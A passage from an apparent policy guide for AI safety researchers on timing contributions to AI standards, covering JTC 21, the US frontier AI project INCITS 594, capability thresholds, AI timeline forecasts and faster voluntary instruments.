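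The value of staff time can also change which option is best. If the institute's other research is worth two points per 100 hours, proposing scope scores −1.0, drafting scores −0.8 and the comment scores 0.1. A group with urgent research of its own may be right to send one good comment and leave committee work to others.

### Reasons to enter early

Later standards documents tend to reuse early wording. JTC 21 took several definitions for its risk management standard from medical-device documents, and ISO's nanotechnology experts refused to change a definition because earlier documents already used it. A researcher who gets a definition right in the first document may not have to argue about it again in later ones.

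Some subjects will also stay off the agenda unless somebody proposes them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says that ISO and IEC respond to their members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda. It quotes a 2019 report by Peter Cihon, who found that AI standards work concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns. Cihon warned that this might not be enough for other aims, such as "a culture of responsible deployment". A comment on an existing draft about data quality can't add those aims to the agenda.

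An institute with an unfinished test can also raise the problem at the scope stage, where evidence of failures matters more than the method. It can decide later whether the test is good enough to put forward.

### Reasons to wait

A committee can turn immature science into a requirement that lasts for years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* summarises NIST's plan for AI standards, which listed shared testing practices and incident response plans among the subjects that were urgent and ready for standardisation. The plan listed techniques for interpreting and explaining models among those that needed more scientific work first.

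Thresholds for dangerous models are a harder case because companies need some rule for deciding when to add safeguards. In comments on NIST's draft guidance on misuse, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) advised against basing release decisions on whether estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit. It wanted NIST to consider other thresholds too, such as ones based on what a model can do and how adequate its safeguards are.

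Capability thresholds can also be wrong. Suppose a standard requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on a biology test, but researchers later find that a model scoring 40% helps novices almost as much. Any company with a model between those scores could release a dangerous model while following the standard, and cite the standard in its defence.

Early work may also be wasted. SC 27 spent more than three years on Simon and Speck before cancelling the project, and JTC 21 set aside contributions to its risk catalogue because it was running late. The chance of survival in the calculation accounts for this risk, but people who have just spent months on a draft will probably overestimate that chance.

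Standards also spread good practice more easily than they create it. Committees often write down what careful companies already do, and other companies then have to catch up. Anyone who proposes a practice that no leading developer follows has to persuade those developers' experts, who may know more about the models than anyone else on the committee. If a finding matters only for the most advanced models, it may be quicker to get one developer to adopt the practice it supports and then present that practice to a committee as something that works.

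This objection is weaker when the leading developers differ from one another. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks setting out how they would manage catastrophic risks. A standard that took the strictest workable provision from each framework could make every company improve somewhere while requiring only measures that at least one company had already tried.

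### Preparing before a process opens

Most of the work can begin before any committee asks for it. The best preparation is to have another laboratory repeat the test. This reduces the chance of a flaw, the deciding factor in the worked example, and helps with committees such as JTC 21 that prefer consolidated findings to experimental research.

The next step is to write the clause. A committee that is short of time can more easily adopt a clause that sets out who must do what, and what record they must keep, than extract one from a 40-page paper. METR's sample safety framework goes further by providing a whole document in the public domain, which a company or drafter can copy without asking permission.

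A published paper gives drafters something to cite and records when the idea was proposed. Comparisons of existing practice especially help a committee that has to reconcile several companies' approaches. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), whose contributors include people from SaferAI, MLCommons and the Standards Council of Canada, compares the frameworks with international risk management standards and identifies where they agree and differ. A drafter could use the first paper to find weak commitments and the second to find standard terms for stronger ones.

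Preparation also reduces the work needed for later submissions. If 200 of the 400 drafting hours in the example went to testing the method and writing the clause, the institute could submit the same material to a second committee with about 200 more hours of work. An institute that expects several chances to submit should therefore be more willing to prepare than it would be based on the net value of any single one.

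### Incidents and scheduled revisions

An accident can lead officials to take up a subject they had left alone for years, as two construction collapses did with OSHA's concrete standards. In AI, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a plan for federal governance after cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Rocco reports in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* that several leading AI companies had offered their own proposals. A group that starts its research on the day of an incident will probably finish after officials have chosen among the plans they already have.

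Incidents also distort officials' priorities. After a break-in by an AI agent, officials will want to hear about computer security, and a sound paper on biological risk may get less attention than before. An institute can keep short, tested proposals on several risks and submit whichever is relevant, but it shouldn't overstate a finding's connection to the incident. If the connection turns out to be weak, officials will be less willing to listen next time.

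Scheduled revisions suit evidence that takes time to gather. By the time a revision begins, companies have used the standard, so a researcher can show how it failed in practice instead of predicting failure. The disadvantage is the wait, which can last many years at ISO and IEC.

If Europe's risk management standard skips its formal vote, JTC 21 will start on the next edition as soon as the first appears, so a researcher whose test isn't ready in 2026 could have another chance to submit it in spring 2027. The first review of the EU's code of practice could follow that summer.

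### INCITS 594, a US standard on frontier AI

A project that opened in 2026 deals directly with the risks that most concern AI safety researchers. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a US standards developer, is writing a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. The framework's reference is INCITS 594202x, where "202x" stands for a publication year not yet fixed. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits INCITS, gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of these risks in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

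ANSI's *Registration Is Open* (2026) described INCITS 594 on 19 May as a "newly approved standards project". The call for participants followed on 16 June. A July conference programme, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), called it a "newly approved framework", but the approval covered only the project, not a finished text. By the summer, INCITS 594 had passed the worked example's scope stage and was entering drafting.

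ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to contact INCITS about contributing. According to INCITS, members of its AI committee have been able to follow the work, comment on drafts or contribute text, and the committee has met online once a month. Members may also attend SC 42's international meetings. INCITS manages US participation in SC 42's parent committee, so a researcher who joins for the frontier project could also take part in the international work on AI.

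People who don't join can comment once there is a public draft. In *Standards Action* (2026), its weekly bulletin, ANSI lists draft American standards and asks for comments that refer to specific sections and suggest alternative wording where appropriate. Some drafts in the 26 June issue had a deadline of 26 July, which is enough time to submit an existing clause but not to run a new experiment.

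The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models, prepared well before the project opened. In September 2025 it commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluation. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argued that the unusual risks of advanced models had produced a "novel risk management instrument", the companies' own safety frameworks, whose threat analysis was more sophisticated than that of other AI developers. The Forum has also published a series of technical reports on putting such frameworks into practice.

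Eight months after those comments, INCITS had a project to write a specialised framework for frontier AI. According to the conference programme, the work would draw on the processes that leading developers had published. ANSI's announcement quotes the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, supporting the project. The project closely matches the Forum's request, but the announcement doesn't identify who proposed it, and other organisations may have wanted it too.

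Starting from the developers' frameworks helps because companies have already tried to apply them, but a gap common to all the frameworks could end up in the standard. Outsiders can add most where the companies share an interest in leaving something vague, such as who may overrule a decision to release a model. Outsiders will probably get some hearing, since Meserole moderated the July panel and its speakers came from NIST, Microsoft and UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

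ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), a report on the conference, describes three problems that speakers discussed. Each would affect the text, and researchers could bring evidence on all of them, though the problems are not an official list of what INCITS has left open.

| Problem | Evidence that could help (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| Using capability thresholds and analysis of possible threats where data on actual harm doesn't exist | The same model falls below a threshold in a basic test and passes it when testers give it ordinary software tools |
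| Writing requirements general enough to last | A clause written for chatbots in 2024 fails to cover agents, while a differently worded one covers both |
| Checking compliance when a system keeps changing | Three of 20 routine updates changed a model's result on a test of dangerous capabilities |

The third suits a small group particularly well. If three out of 20 updates change the test result, a certificate based on one test is unreliable, and the standard could require companies to repeat the test after specified kinds of update. The group would not need to know how much risk society should accept.

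A group with a replicated result on any of these problems should submit it to INCITS during drafting. A group with only a promising method would do better to ask for a general requirement, such as retesting after major updates, and leave the choice of test to a document that is easier to revise.

### Slow standards and fast AI

The first AI Act standard appeared just over three years after the Commission's request, and ISO and IEC normally allow three years for a project. If INCITS 594 took as long, it would appear in about May 2029. Companies would then need time to adopt it. Leaders of US standards organisations said at a July meeting that adoption often continues well after publication (ANSI, 2026).

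Some forecasters expect AI to change fundamentally before then. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which is a different milestone. If the first forecast is right, a standard published in 2029 would arrive about two years after the change it was meant to prepare for, whereas Erdil's estimate would leave time to revise it once or twice first.

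Suppose the institute in the worked example thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress will make the standard irrelevant before companies use it. The expected effects then halve, so proposing scope scores −0.5, drafting scores −0.4, and only the comment stays positive, at 0.05. Someone who believes the shorter forecasts should therefore be much more reluctant to spend 400 hours on a committee.

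Halving every effect is too crude, because some requirements stay useful longer than others. A test built from 500 job applications may be useless for the next generation of hiring software. A duty to test again after a major change and report the result to someone outside the product team could still be useful when the models are far more capable. A shorter forecast is therefore also a reason to propose duties like this one. Developers may start following a good draft before it is final, so some of the benefit would arrive sooner.

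The White House has shown that a voluntary instrument can be much faster. President Trump issued an executive order in June 2026, and by early July the government was negotiating with AI companies over standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The government finalised a framework for testing such models in August. By mid-October the White House and leading companies had also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026) describes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

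Outsiders had little to respond to because the White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Researchers can't correct a clause they haven't seen, so anyone not invited to the talks may have almost no chance of changing the text. Companies can also leave a voluntary commitment more easily than they can escape a legal duty.

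*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* describes a similar trade-off at the international level. It predicts that a small group of like-minded governments would respond quickly and expertly but have little legitimacy outside the group. A body as broad as SC 42 has that legitimacy but is slow. The paper suggests using several groups at once for different kinds of standard, with government safety institutes keeping them consistent.

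Standards organisations are trying to work faster while keeping their processes open. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association has a provisional procedure that gets technical guidance to the market quickly and allows for full consensus later. The Linux Foundation's Community Specification lets software developers write a specification with the tools they already use and then submit it to ISO and IEC.

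NIST's zero drafts are another attempt, and the process NIST describes includes several rounds of public comment. But NIST released the first zero draft, on documentation for datasets and models, only in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). A standards body must still put the draft through its own process, so the pilot may shorten the later debate more than it shortens the total time.

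The best argument for faster instruments is that they can contain the parts of a standard that go out of date. A formal standard could require developers to test for dangerous cyber capabilities with a current, independently checked method, and a safety institute could publish a list of methods and update it every few months. The committee would have to agree on who keeps the list and how methods are added. Researchers could then submit a new test to the institute when it was ready, without waiting for the next edition of the standard.
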